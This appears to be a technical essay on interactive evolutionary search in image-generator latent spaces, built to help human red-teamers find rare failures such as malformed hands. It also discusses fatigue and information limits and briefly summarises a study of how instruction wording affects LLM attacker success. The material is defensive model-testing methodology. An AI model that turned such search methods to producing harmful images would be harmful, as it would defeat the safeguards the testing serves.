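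Bodin and colleagues offer a different rule, which also works for three or more parents. They add the parents with any weights and divide the result by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For example, to blend three images equally, the program adds their vectors and divides by √3. This did slightly better than spherical interpolation in their test, at 67.4%. But the rule assumes unrelated parents, and after the first generation many parents are siblings. In the extreme case of two identical parents, it makes the child 1.41 times too long, so spherical interpolation is safer in a breeding loop.

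Uniform crossover is still a reasonable choice. It can produce many different children from one pair of parents, whereas spherical interpolation can only produce points along one arc. But crossover children lie further from their parents, at about 60 degrees from each if the parents are unrelated, compared with 45 degrees for the midpoint of the arc. If nearby vectors give similar images, the midpoint should look more like both parents. A tool could use both methods.

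For mutation, He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search*, use the rule

z′ = √(1 − b²) z + b e,

where z is the parent, e is a fresh Gaussian vector and b is the strength. The first term shrinks the parent just enough to make room for the noise, so the variance stays at (1 − b²) + b² = 1. With b = 0 the child is a copy, and with b = 1 it is a new random draw. With b = 0.5 it keeps 0.87 of the parent and lies about 30 degrees away. The rule also tends to pull a vector that is already too long back towards normal length.

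Strong mutation may still lose whatever made the first image promising. After ten rounds at b = 0.5, only 0.87¹⁰, or about 0.24, of the original vector is left. It makes sense to start with a large b and reduce it as the red-teamer gets closer to the target.

Jajal and colleagues keep additive mutation but use small steps, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Ten such mutations in a row lengthen a vector by about 5%. That is harmless for a vector of 20 numbers, but a vector of 16,384 numbers grows from a length of 128 to 134, which is clearly too long. The rule from He and colleagues is better for long vectors.

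### One generation by hand

Suppose that a generator takes four numbers and the screen shows six images of the nurse holding a cup. The red-teamer selects image A, where two fingertips run together, and image B, where the thumb is too long. Their vectors are the two parents from the earlier crossover example. A program that keeps the parents and uses the length-preserving operators might build the next six candidates like this:

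| Candidate | How the program makes it | Vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy of A | (0.40, −1.10, 0.90, 0.20) | 1.49 |
| 2 | Copy of B | (−0.70, 0.30, 1.50, −0.60) | 1.79 |
| 3 | Spherical midpoint of A and B | (−0.19, −0.51, 1.53, −0.25) | 1.64 |
| 4 | Uniform crossover: first two numbers from A, last two from B | (0.40, −1.10, 1.50, −0.60) | 1.99 |
| 5 | Mutation of candidate 4 with b = 0.5 | (0.95, −0.70, 1.15, −0.92) | 1.89 |
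| 6 | Fresh random draw | (−1.30, 0.60, −0.20, 1.10) | 1.82 |

For candidate 3, the program finds the angle between A and B. It multiplies them number by number and adds the products, which gives 0.62. Dividing this sum by the product of the two lengths gives a cosine of 0.233, so the angle is 76.5 degrees. At the midpoint, both weights are sin 38.3° / sin 76.5° = 0.637. The first number in candidate 3, for example, is 0.637 × (0.40 − 0.70) = −0.19. A plain average would have given (−0.15, −0.40, 1.20, −0.20), with a length of 1.29, shorter than either parent.

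For candidate 5, the program drew the noise vector e = (1.2, 0.5, −0.3, −0.8). Candidate 5's first coordinate is therefore 0.866 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.95. Deep Interactive Evolution, with its slider at 0.5, would have added half of e to candidate 4 without first shrinking candidate 4, giving a vector of length 2.13.

All of these lengths would be plausible for a vector of four numbers, but the errors accumulate over generations and matter more in a latent space with many dimensions.

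The generator now draws the six images. Candidates 3 and 4 are the most likely to combine the fused fingertips with the long thumb, but they may not. If candidate 3 has a normal hand, the red-teamer has wasted only one judgement, and both parents are still on the screen.

### Crossover in diffusion models

Spherical interpolation of the starting noise is enough for a diffusion model that adds no noise later. If the model adds fresh noise at every step, two children of the same parents can inherit the right starting noise and still differ considerably. Kumada and colleagues found that this added noise influenced their images more than the starting noise did.

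Diffusion Crossover treats the whole series of noise arrays as the genotype. The program stores the starting noise and the noise added at each of the 1,000 steps. When the user selects two parents, the program picks a random mixing proportion for each child and spherically interpolates between the parents' noise at each step.

The parameter t_interp sets how many early steps use this inherited noise. In the remaining steps the model draws fresh noise, which works as mutation. Higher values make the children more like their parents and one another. The program raises t_interp each generation, so the search starts broad and narrows. When Kumada and colleagues raised t_interp from 100 to 900 steps in tests on handwritten fives and pictures of sofas, variety among the children fell significantly in nine of ten runs.

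They also tried the full loop, with ten images per generation and exactly two parents. One run produced mostly thick, bold fives by the sixth generation, and another produced mostly L-shaped sofas by the seventh. The researchers selected the parents themselves, so the trial shows that the loop can work but not how well it would work for anyone else. They acknowledge that an independent user study is still needed.

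The child sofas inherited their parents' overall shape more reliably than their cushions. Diffusion models settle the layout in the early steps and the fine detail later, and the inherited noise covers the early steps. Children should therefore inherit layout failures, such as a missing object, fairly reliably. They may not inherit fused fingertips unless t_interp is high enough to cover the steps in which the fingers form.

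Generating each population of ten images took 40 to 50 seconds on a graphics card. At that speed, someone going through 12.7 generations would spend nearly ten minutes waiting and would see half as many images as the volunteers in the shoe and face study. Kumada and colleagues expect samplers with fewer steps to cut the wait but did not test any. Storage is also a burden, since a 256-by-256-pixel picture of a sofa needs at least 65 million random numbers.

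For most red-teaming, a sampler without added noise is simpler because the program then has only one array to store, cross and mutate. An automatic search by He and colleagues first evolves the starting noise, then saves partly denoised images and mutates those. They did this mainly to reduce computing time, but a red-teamer could use it to vary details such as the fingers while the nurse and the cup stay roughly where they are.

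Other settings should stay fixed during a run. Merabishvili and colleagues point out that guidance, which controls how closely a diffusion model follows its prompt, trades variety for quality much as truncation does in a GAN. If the guidance changes between generations, the red-teamer can't tell whether a hand got worse because of its vector or the setting.

### Changing the instruction

A red-teamer should pick images that are closer to failing, such as one in which the nurse's fingers are slightly fused. In design studies, people instead pick what they like or what resembles a target.

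No study has tested this instruction in a latent space, but a related result is encouraging. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), 40 participants with training in machine learning looked for errors in image classifiers, object detectors and captioning models. They found almost twice as many errors with a tool that based its suggestions on earlier failures as with a version that didn't. That version also lacked automatic labelling and suggestions of new topics, so building on earlier failures may explain only part of the gain.

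The participants also had a strict definition of failure, which covered only errors in recognising objects or actions that would "egregiously mislead a visually impaired user". Red-teamers need an equally concrete definition, because without one they have little basis for judging what is "closer to failing".

The exact wording of the instructions probably matters. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions from five real red-teaming exercises into 45 versions and gave them to a language model that attacked other language models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions explicitly defined harm and 18.7% when they didn't. The examples and definitions were carried over from the original instructions, so other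 differences between the five originals may explain part of these gaps.

These results come from simulated attackers and may not hold for people. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition may trigger a safety refusal, but this is unlikely to be a problem with a human rater looking at hands. Examples seem worth including, although a person who has seen three pictures of fused fingers may overlook a hand with two thumbs. Feffer and colleagues also recommend publishing the instructions with the results, because a success rate means little without them.

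For the nurse and the cup, the instruction might read: "We are looking for hands with fused, missing or extra fingers. Select every image whose hand looks closer to that than the hands in the other images, even if the flaw is small. If no hand is closer, select nothing. If a hand is already clearly wrong, save the image as a find."

Raters should be able to select nothing. If they had to choose when every hand on the screen was faultless, they would pick at random, and the search would breed from those picks. Deep Interactive Evolution has no rule for this case, because an empty selection leaves no parents to cross. A red-teaming tool should respond with a new screen of images generated from random vectors.

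### Keeping an archive of finds

Because a red-teamer needs every failure found along the way, the tool should have a "save" button separate from the selection of parents. Each entry in the archive should record the latent vector, the prompt, the model version, all the sampler settings and any noise added during generation, so that someone else can reproduce the image. It should also record the parents, so that if the saved failures turn out to come from overlong vectors, the red-teamer can trace where in the search the vectors became too long.

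An archive can also steer the search. DeepJanus, an automatic tool for testing image classifiers and other deep learning systems, uses one to avoid searching the same areas repeatedly. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) explains that the tool rewards candidates that differ from those already in the archive and replaces part of the population when the search stagnates. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) adapts the archive to tests of applications built on language models. Both methods use a program rather than human raters to judge candidates.

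The program could leave out children that lie very close to a saved find, for example within the 30 degrees that one mutation at b = 0.5 usually covers, so that the red-teamer doesn't have to judge twenty versions of the same broken hand. They could still find the same kind of failure elsewhere, since two unrelated vectors can both produce fused fingers. Thumbnails of the archive beside the main screen would help them notice when a new find matches an old one. They could then abandon that line and start again from random vectors.

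## Estimating how many choices the search needs

Before starting a search, a red-teamer can estimate how long it will take. Information theory gives the minimum number of screens for any breeding method, and the theory of evolution strategies gives the speed of a real method on an easy problem. For a failure that one latent vector in a million produces, the minimum is five screens of 20 images. A real search might need anywhere from seven screens to several thousand, depending mainly on how many independent directions in the latent space affect the failure.

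### The information limit

Suppose the rater picks one of the 20 images on each screen, and the program draws all its random numbers in advance, so that only the picks decide which images come next. There is one possible first screen, 20 possible second screens, 400 third screens and 8,000 fourth screens. Together they contain about 168,000 images. If the failure could lie anywhere in the latent space, each image has a one-in-a-million chance of showing it, so the chance of finding it by the fourth screen is at most 17%. The fifth screen adds 3.2 million possible images and is the first at which the search could succeed reliably.

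The same result follows from counting bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. A pick from K images carries at most log₂(K) bits, or 4.3 bits for 20 images. Locating an unknown region of probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, or 19.9 bits for one in a million. Dividing 19.9 by 4.3 gives 4.6, so the search needs at least five picks. Random sampling would need a million images on average, or 50,000 screens of 20.

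Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, prove a general version of this limit. If each generation ends in one of K possible answers and the search has to succeed with probability 1 − δ, the number of generations is at least

[log(1/p) + log(1 − δ)] / log K.

The proof makes no assumption about how the program breeds candidates, so its limit holds for any method of crossover or mutation. Sims's count of a million paths uses the same arithmetic and is also an upper limit, because many paths in a real search end in similar pictures.

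Letting the rater choose several parents raises the limit on how much information each selection can convey. A rater who may select any subset of 20 images has 2²⁰ possible answers, or 20 bits, so in theory a single selection could locate a one-in-a-million failure. Selecting exactly three images gives 1,140 possible answers, or 10.2 bits, so the search would need at least two selections. But no known program could locate a failure from one set of choices, and a rater who usually picks the same two or three obvious candidates conveys far less than 20 bits.

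Showing 40 images per screen instead of 20 doubles the rater's work but adds only one bit of information to each pick.

### Speed on a smooth problem

Evolution strategies are evolutionary algorithms that search over lists of numbers by adding Gaussian noise. In their standard test problem, a candidate's score is its squared distance from a target, so the scores form a smooth, round bowl with the target at the bottom. In the simplest strategy, the program makes 20 mutated copies of one parent, and the copy closest to the target becomes the next parent.

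The speed of this search follows from a short calculation, which Arnold (2007) sets out in *Foundations of Real-Valued Evolutionary Algorithms*. Let n be the number of values in the vector, R the distance to the target and σ the standard deviation of the mutation. Only one direction leads straight to the target. The largest of 20 Gaussian draws is 1.87 on average, so the best copy moves about 1.87σ in that direction. But the mutation also moves the copy sideways in all the other directions, which costs about nσ²/2R. The net gain is therefore

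1.87σ − nσ²/2R.

The gain is largest when σ = 1.87R/n, where it equals 1.74R/n. At this setting, the distance shrinks by a fraction of 1.74/n per generation. Arnold credits the formula to Rechenberg's 1984 work and lists Beyer's book *The Theory of Evolution Strategies* (2001) among the main references.

The table compares this speed with the information limit. Halving the distance to a point in n dimensions takes n bits, because the volume around the target shrinks by a factor of 2 for each dimension. The last column assumes 20 generations, the most that Takagi considers usual for a person.

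| Numbers in the vector | Fewest generations to halve the distance, with single picks | Generations on the bowl | Distance covered in 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 8 | over 80% |
| 512 | 119 | 200 | 7% |
| 16,384 | 3,800 | 6,500 | 0.2% |

On this problem, evolution takes less than twice the minimum number of generations. The search is slow because its target is a single point in 16,384 dimensions, which is far smaller than a region that one random vector in a million hits. Another breeding method wouldn't help much. Teytaud and Gelly show that in n dimensions, any method based only on comparing candidates shrinks the distance to the target by a factor of 1 − O(1/n) per comparison at best, even on very easy problems. Their limit doesn't cover gradient methods such as SAGE, because a gradient supplies a number for every dimension at once.

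Averaging several parents roughly doubles the search speed for long vectors. If the rater selects the best five images and the program averages their vectors, the average keeps their shared movement in the useful direction, while their sideways movements partly cancel. The same calculation then gives about 3.7/n per generation, or roughly 100 generations instead of 200 for 512 numbers. This is consistent with the information limit, since choosing five images from 20 can provide up to 13.9 bits.

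Small screens also use judgements more efficiently. Arnold gives a best rate of 0.202/n for a search that makes one child at a time and keeps the better of parent and child. The best-of-20 search gains only 0.087/n per image. Arnold makes an exception when all the children can be evaluated in parallel. Someone scanning a grid comes fairly close to that, so 20 images on a screen may still be a sensible choice.

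These figures are optimistic. The formula assumes a large n, so the result for 20 numbers is only approximate. It also assumes that the program always uses the best step size, which depends on the unknown distance to the target, and that the rater always picks the right image. The last assumption is hard to defend in a large space. With 16,384 numbers, a mutation of the best size moves each vector by only 1.5% of the remaining distance, so the rater would have to find the best of 20 nearly identical pictures. Larger steps would make the differences visible, but on the bowl, any step more than twice the best size takes even the best copy further from the target on average.

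### How many directions matter

A failure rarely occurs at only a single point in the latent space, so a red-teamer doesn't need to get all 16,384 numbers right. If the failure depends on only k directions, movement in the others doesn't affect it, and k replaces n in the formula. In the extreme case, k is 1 and the failure occurs whenever the vector lies far enough along one direction. If a random vector has a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a failure, the threshold is 4.75 standard deviations from the centre.

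The best image on a random first screen lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations along that direction. Mutating it with the length-preserving rule from He and colleagues, at the best strength for each generation, gives an average position of 1.87√t on screen t. This average reaches 4.94 on the seventh screen and passes the threshold, whatever the length of the latent vector. The best strength, b = 1/√t, falls from 0.71 on the second screen to 0.38 on the seventh. Steps of that size should visibly change the images.

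The next table compares this best case with random sampling and the information limit.

| How often random vectors fail | Random screens needed on average | Minimum with single picks | Evolution along one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 in a million | 50,000 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in a billion | 50 million | 7 | 11 |

Evolution has no advantage at a failure rate of 2.7%, the rate for brittle categories in Stable Diffusion 2.1. It starts to help somewhere between that rate and 0.1%. A red-teamer can roughly estimate the rate by looking at random images first. If 100 images show no failure, the rate is probably below 3%, and if 1,000 show none, it is probably below 0.3%.

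Nobody has measured how many latent directions affect whether hands come out malformed, or how many affect most other failures red-teamers might look for. The number could be small, since a hand is malformed if only a few of its properties are wrong, but those properties may depend on the latent vector in a complicated way. Restricting the search to a few directions at a time would help only if they include the ones that affect the failure.

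### When the images become too similar

Even a rater who judges well at the start may struggle later, because the candidates become more alike. In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) calculate how much this slows a search that relies on pairwise comparisons, such as an eye test where the optician changes the lens and asks whether it is better or worse. They consider smooth, bowl-like problems and measure error as how far the score reached is from the best possible score.

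If the person is equally reliable however similar the two options are, the error can shrink exponentially with the number of comparisons, T. The lower limit on the error has the form exp(−cT/n), where c is a constant. Each halving of the error then takes about the same number of comparisons.

But people's answers usually approach a coin toss as the options become more alike. A standard model of human comparisons adds Gaussian noise to each option's perceived quality. Under that model, the error can't shrink faster than √(n/T), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. On a bowl, the error grows with the square of the distance, so halving the distance means quartering the error, which takes sixteen times as many comparisons. A search that needed 100 comparisons to get within a certain distance of its target would need about 1,600 to get within half that distance and 25,600 to get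 within a quarter.

Jamieson and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves the same rate in T, apart from slowly growing factors, so the limit is nearly achievable. Their results don't specify the constants for human raters and concern smooth problems with one best point. Still, they are a good reason to stop when the search reaches any clear failure, because trying to breed the worst possible hand would use most of the judgements on differences the rater can barely see.

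### Failures with nothing in between

If every image is either faultless or plainly broken, a rater looking for a one-in-a-million failure finds nothing to select in 99.998% of random screens. Because the answer is so predictable, each screen provides only about 0.0003 bits of information. Collecting 19.9 bits at that rate would take about 58,000 screens, roughly as many as random sampling needs.

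*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that more ambitious objectives tend to give less informative guidance. Red-teaming may have the same problem. If developers have already removed the common minor faults, the remaining serious failures may have few visible near misses around them.

People can notice some flaws that a yes-or-no detector misses. When Liu and colleagues gave the image generator DeepFloyd prompts with difficult actions, such as a cat chasing dogs, about a third of the images contained all the requested objects but made them look strange or distorted. A detector that checks only for a cat would pass those images. Classifiers also labelled one unrecognisable picture a Dalmatian, apparently because of its white texture with black spots.

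People also agreed fairly well when they scored images from 1 to 5. For 76% of the images, the variance among the three scores was at most 0.222, so at least two people gave the same score and the third was within a point of it. This is encouraging, but people could have agreed closely because most images were obviously right or obviously wrong, and the figure doesn't show how many were near misses.

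A program doesn't have to give yes-or-no answers either. SAGE followed the classifiers' probabilities, which can fall gradually while the object is still recognisable.

Raters may also see a flaw without recognizing that it leads to a worse one. A red-teamer who already has one failure could test this by making pairs of images that both look acceptable, with one generated from a vector much closer to the failure, and asking other people to guess which image that is. Someone who is right 60% of the time conveys only 0.03 bits per pair, so locating a one-in-a-million failure would take nearly 700 pairs even if the search used the answers perfectly. At 90% accuracy, the minimum falls to 38 pairs.

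### Misleading intermediate steps

Sometimes the images do differ visibly, but choosing the ones that look closest to the target leads the search away from it. The best-known example is Picbreeder, a website where people evolved abstract images and could build on images others had published. According to *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), each screen showed 15 images and users selected one or more as parents. Most possible images were shapeless blobs, yet users found thousands of interesting ones, including a butterfly and a skull.

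Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve six of these images again. They used the same software, but a program selected the parents by comparing each candidate's brightness pattern with the target's. They ran 20 searches per target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations of 150 images. The software had already produced all six images, so they knew it could draw them.

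| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful searches out of 20 | Average generations in successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Each failed search went through 4.5 million images. Users had originally evolved the skull in 74 generations of 15 images, or 1,110 images in total. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the users who selected them were not looking for a skull. A program that rewards resemblance to a skull would have discarded those ancestors. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of resemblance would do even worse, because it would penalise the necessary early images more heavily.

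The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because Picbreeder's users found a skull among thousands of other images, and nobody knows how long they would have needed to find one on request. Woolley and Stanley write that evolving the skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person, but they don't report an experiment that tests this. The study is therefore evidence about how hard it is to reach one particular image, but not that people search better than programs.

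Unlike a trained generator, Picbreeder used small networks that gained new parts as they evolved, so the search had to find the right network structure as well as the right connection weights. In a preliminary test, Woolley and Stanley fixed the correct structure for the simple pattern and evolved only its five weights. The search succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, with a median of 135 generations. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) similarly reports that gradient descent on a fixed network can reproduce Picbreeder images well, although evolution towards a single target fails. Because a trained generator's structure is also fixed, its latent space may be less misleading.

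A red-teamer can still run into the same problem. Slightly fused fingers may be in a part of the latent space where hands never get much worse, while the path to a badly malformed hand goes through normal hands in an unusual grip. A red-teamer who selected only the most fused fingers would then get stuck. If several generations bring no improvement, it makes sense to select a few images that are merely unusual, or to start again.

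Switching goals is another option. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* cites later experiments in which automatic searches did better when they could change goals along the way. In red-teaming, someone looking for fused fingers should therefore follow up an arm that bends the wrong way if one appears.

### A wide target

Reaching an area of the latent space takes less searching than reaching one particular image, such as the skull. Takagi contrasts designing the next model of a familiar car, where many designs could look like a natural successor, with reconstructing a suspect's face, where the portrait has to match one person. Looking for any malformed hand is like designing the car, because many different images would meet the red-teamer's goal.

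A tasting experiment described by Arnold shows how much this can help. Experts evolved a coffee blend to match a target taste by picking the best of five blends in each generation. After 11 generations, they could no longer distinguish the result from the target. Its composition was very different from what the experts would have chosen, so at least two different recipes tasted the same. But a coffee blend has at most ten ingredients, so this search is far easier than one in a large latent space.

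On the bowl, a wider failure region shortens the search, but the search still takes longer in higher dimensions. If the region is so wide that the search only has to come 10% closer to its centre, a search over vectors of 512 numbers takes about 31 generations, instead of the 200 needed to halve the distance. With vectors of 16,384 numbers, it still takes about 990.

A broader definition of failure helps random sampling more than it helps evolutionary search. If a red-teamer accepts ten equally rare kinds of failure instead of one, the chance that a random image shows an acceptable failure rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. The average number of random screens falls from 50,000 to 5,000, but the minimum number of picks falls only from five to four. Someone who would accept almost any failure should therefore look through more random images before starting to evolve them.

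## How long a person can keep judging well

The usual estimate is that a person can judge 10 to 20 generations before fatigue ends the search. It comes from experience with design tools and doesn't distinguish fatigue from boredom or a change of mind. Red-teamers may last longer than designers, since they are often paid and can take turns. But some of the images they look for can harm them, and a successful search produces more of those images with each generation.

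### Where the limit of 10 to 20 generations comes from

In a 2001 survey of about 250 papers, Takagi writes that fatigue usually limits a search to at most 10 or 20 generations in normal use. He adds that screen size limits the population when the candidates are images, and memory limits it when they are sounds or films, which people take in one after another. The passage cites no experiment for the number of generations, which seems to sum up what Takagi had seen across many systems. That has some value, but it doesn't show whether people stopped because they were tired, because they were satisfied or because the study was over.

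*Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to Minimize User Fatigue in IEC* (Pallez, Collard and colleagues, 2007) describes the classical system as using about 20 candidates and about 20 generations. Bontrager and colleagues' volunteers averaged 12.7 generations, but they had been told to complete at least ten. Makin (2016) tracked 20 generations of evolving patterns. A run that stops at generation 20 can't show how well the person would have judged generation 30.

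A limit counted in generations is also hard to transfer from one system to another, because generations differ in size. Twenty generations of five coffee blends require 100 tastings, while 20 generations of 40 images require 800 judgements. Rating every image from 1 to 5 is also more work than clicking on three of them. *Discussion on the Department of Evaluation for Multi-Objective interactive Genetic Algoritm*, by Kobayashi, Hiroyasu and colleagues, reports that a new rating interface significantly reduced users' fatigue in an experiment. For video, playing time may limit the session before fatigue does. Twenty ten-second clips take more than three minutes to watch, so 15 generations take 50 minutes even if the rater decides instantly.

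One reason measurements are scarce is that researchers can't repeat a test with people many times under identical conditions. Takagi (2008), in *New Types of IEC Applications and Latest Research on Reducing User Fatigue*, points this out and recommends simulated users for developing methods against fatigue. A simulated user scores the candidates on each screen with a hidden formula, divides the range between the best and worst scores into, say, five equal levels, and reports only each candidate's level. This imitates the coarse, relative way people rate, but not their fatigue. Such a simulation can therefore show that a method needs fewer judgements, but not how many a person could have made. Ten years later, Takagi (2018), in *Three Research Directions of Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, still listed reducing fatigue as one of the field's three directions.

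### Tiredness, boredom, frustration and changing preferences

People use the word "fatigue" for at least four different problems. A tired rater judges less well despite trying, and needs rest. A bored rater has seen too many near-identical images and may recover as soon as the program shows something new. A frustrated rater wants to do something the program doesn't support, such as keep an image or redraw a bad screen. A rater's preferences can also change with practice, in which case the later judgements may be better.

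A red-teaming tool can record signs of each, though every sign has another possible explanation.

| Problem | Signs to record | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Slower choices; different picks when the same screen returns; high scores for mental demand and effort | The rater's idea of the failure has changed |
| Boredom | Shorter viewing times; fewer eye movements between candidates | The choice has become easy |
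| Frustration | More redraws, restarts and empty selections; high scores for frustration | The screens contain nothing worth selecting |
| Changed preference | Late picks that differ from early ones but agree with each other | The rater remembers the previous answer |

The workload scores in the table can come from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with six items: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. It takes little time, but people usually fill it in at the end, so it can't show when in the session the rater began to struggle.

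To test fairly whether a rater still judges consistently, the program has to show the same images together again. If the tool copies selected parents unchanged into the next generation, the rater sees those images twice, but the images around them have changed. Takagi gives the example of an image that scores 3 out of 5 in one generation and 2 in the next, probably because the other images have improved and it looks worse beside them.

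One session provides too few repeated choices to show reliably whether a rater becomes less consistent. Suppose a rater who sees the same options again makes the same choice 90% of the time in the first half of a session and 70% in the second. With ten repeated choices in each half, we would expect nine matches in the first and seven in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. With about 30 in each half, the difference would be twice its standard error. A team would therefore have to pool several sessions to detect a decline of this size.

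Repeats can also help distinguish tiredness from a change of preference. The program can show an early screen twice near the end of the session, some minutes apart. If the two late answers agree but differ from the early one, the rater has probably settled on a different criterion. If the late answers also disagree with each other, tiredness is more likely.

There is experimental evidence that preferences can change. In *Analysis of Changes Occurring to Interactive Evolutionary Computation Users*, Take, Onishi and colleagues (2021) had people repeat the same interactive evolution task several times in a row, in independent runs. Most of them became more aware of their own preference over the runs. The researchers also calculated the mutual information between pairs of positions in the genotypes, which measures how well the value at one position predicts the value at the other, and found that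 it corresponded well to the users' awareness.

This task was about personal preference, and awareness doesn't guarantee accuracy. Still, a program shouldn't treat every late change of mind as an error. A red-teamer who has seen 200 hands may have learned to spot a joint that bends the wrong way, or may have come to accept it as normal. The recorded picks look the same in both cases, so the team needs a written definition of the failure and a few reference images to compare with the late picks.

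An image's position on the screen can also influence whether the rater picks it. In *The Effects of Button Arrangement on Evaluations in interactive Genetic Algorithms*, Yoneda, Tanaka and colleagues varied where they placed the button that leads to the next screen. Candidates vertically closer to the button tended to receive higher ratings, and moving the candidates changed the final result of the search. A tool should therefore shuffle the images and record the position of each pick. If picks near the button become more frequent late in a session, the rater may just be trying to get through the screens.

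### What eye tracking can show

Pallez and colleagues wanted to spare users the work of rating altogether. In their method, the user only looks at the candidates and indicates when they have finished. An eye tracker then supplies three numbers for each candidate: the viewing time d, the number of times t that the gaze moved to it, and the average pupil diameter p. The program estimates the candidate's fitness as

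αd + βt + γp,

where α, β and γ are weights that the researchers have to find by experiment. The assumption is that people look longer and more often at what they prefer.

The same data could reveal fatigue. Pallez and colleagues suggest that if the user's gaze moves between candidates much less often, or the user spends less and less time on each generation, the user is probably bored and the program could offer a pause. They add that shorter viewing times could also mean the user is quickly converging on a very good solution, and that detecting fatigue needs more research. A red-teaming tool could distinguish boredom from convergence by occasionally showing a screen of fresh random images, because convergence can't explain why a rater would hurry through those too.

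Their experiment tested very little of this. Eye trackers were expensive, so users moved a mouse to wherever they were looking, which the researchers call tedious. The task was to find the brightest of eight colours, each encoded as a string of 24 bits. The centre of the screen was left empty because the eyes drift there. The colours became brighter over the first nine generations, but users could also click on a favourite to raise its score. Pallez and colleagues expected eye tracking to at least double the number of generations, but gave no measurement to support this. The mouse also couldn't measure pupil size, which would have been hard to interpret in this task because pupils shrink in front of bright colours whatever the viewer thinks of them.

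Follow-up work used more people. *Towards a human eye behavior model by applying Data Mining Techniques* analyses gaze data from about 80 people to set the method's parameters, and *Analyzing human gaze path during an interactive optimization task* proposes using gaze in real time to predict which candidates matter to the user. Both aim to replace explicit choices, which is a different goal from finding out when a person's judgement starts to fail.

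Makin's study used an eye tracker to score abstract patterns by how well they attracted and held the viewer's gaze, and used the scores to select which patterns bred. When participants looked for symmetry, the patterns became more symmetrical over the 20 generations. When they looked for patterns they liked, symmetry increased less, and when they looked around freely, it didn't increase at all. This suggests that a person's gaze can steer a search if they have a clear task.

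Red-teamers have a clear task, but their gaze may still give the program the wrong signal. *Hands-free Evolution of 3D-printable Objects via Eye Tracking* (2013) argues that novel designs may attract attention involuntarily. The paper treats this as an advantage, which it may be for a designer, but a red-teamer looking for fused fingers could spend several seconds on a strange cup. They may also look away from a disturbing picture, and the program would then give a low score to the kind of image they were searching for. Gaze seems more useful as a record of attention than as a replacement for clicks.

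### One session in numbers

A session of 15 generations with 20 images each requires 300 judgements. If the generator needs 45 seconds per round, waiting adds about 11 minutes. The total then depends on how closely the rater has to look:

| Time per image | Judging | Waiting | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 5 seconds | 25 minutes | 11 minutes | 36 minutes |
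| 10 seconds | 50 minutes | 11 minutes | 61 minutes |

Two seconds may be enough to notice a missing object, but five or ten are more realistic for newer image models, whose faults often become visible only on closer inspection. Waiting time would also double, to more than 22 minutes, at the speed of Kumada and colleagues' diffusion model. These waits rest the eyes but make it harder to remember the previous screen.

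One session has room for two searches in the best case from the earlier estimates, where a one-in-a-million failure lies along a single direction and evolution takes seven screens to find it. Halving the distance to a target in 512 dimensions takes about 200 generations, which would require more than 13 sessions and 4,000 judgements. In 16,384 dimensions, it would take more than 430 sessions.

Stamina therefore matters most for searches of moderate difficulty. Even a rater who can manage 40 generations per sitting, rather than 15, needs five sittings for the 512-dimensional problem. No realistic gain in endurance would help with the largest problem.

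### Does the limit apply to red-teamers?

A red-teamer looks at the same kind of grid as a designer and repeats the same small decision. The images may be even duller, because most outputs of a good generator have no faults. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people involved in red-teaming in China. One practitioner described repetitive labelling as mentally exhausting and compared it to taking part in psychological experiments for one or two hours.

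On the other hand, red-teaming is often a job, and people who do it for a living can train for it, take breaks and continue the next day. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems. The nine red-teamers among them reported a median of 15 hours of exposure to such content a week, with 1.5 hours a day at a stretch. Two 36-minute sessions and a break, or 30 generations, would fit in that stretch. But the red-teamers also wrote prompts and did other varied work, and the survey asked about exposure and well-being without testing how well anyone judged after an hour.

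Paying people keeps them working but doesn't necessarily keep them attentive. Many of the workers Zhang and colleagues studied felt pressure to work long hours because their employers counted time or volume. A red-teamer with a quota of 300 images can meet it by clicking quickly. Red-teamers may also lack training and experience. More than half of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had done red-teaming for less than a year, and one of the red teams consisted of four part-time interns.

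The strongest reason to expect fatigue to limit red-teaming differently from design is that a red-teamer judges by a criterion outside their own taste. A designer's search depends on one person because a second designer would take it in a different direction. "Hands with fused, missing or extra fingers" means roughly the same to everyone, so one red-teamer can save the population and another can continue from it. Fatigue then limits how long each person works but not how long the search can run. Handovers make the judgments less consistent, since two people will not apply the criterion in exactly the same way.

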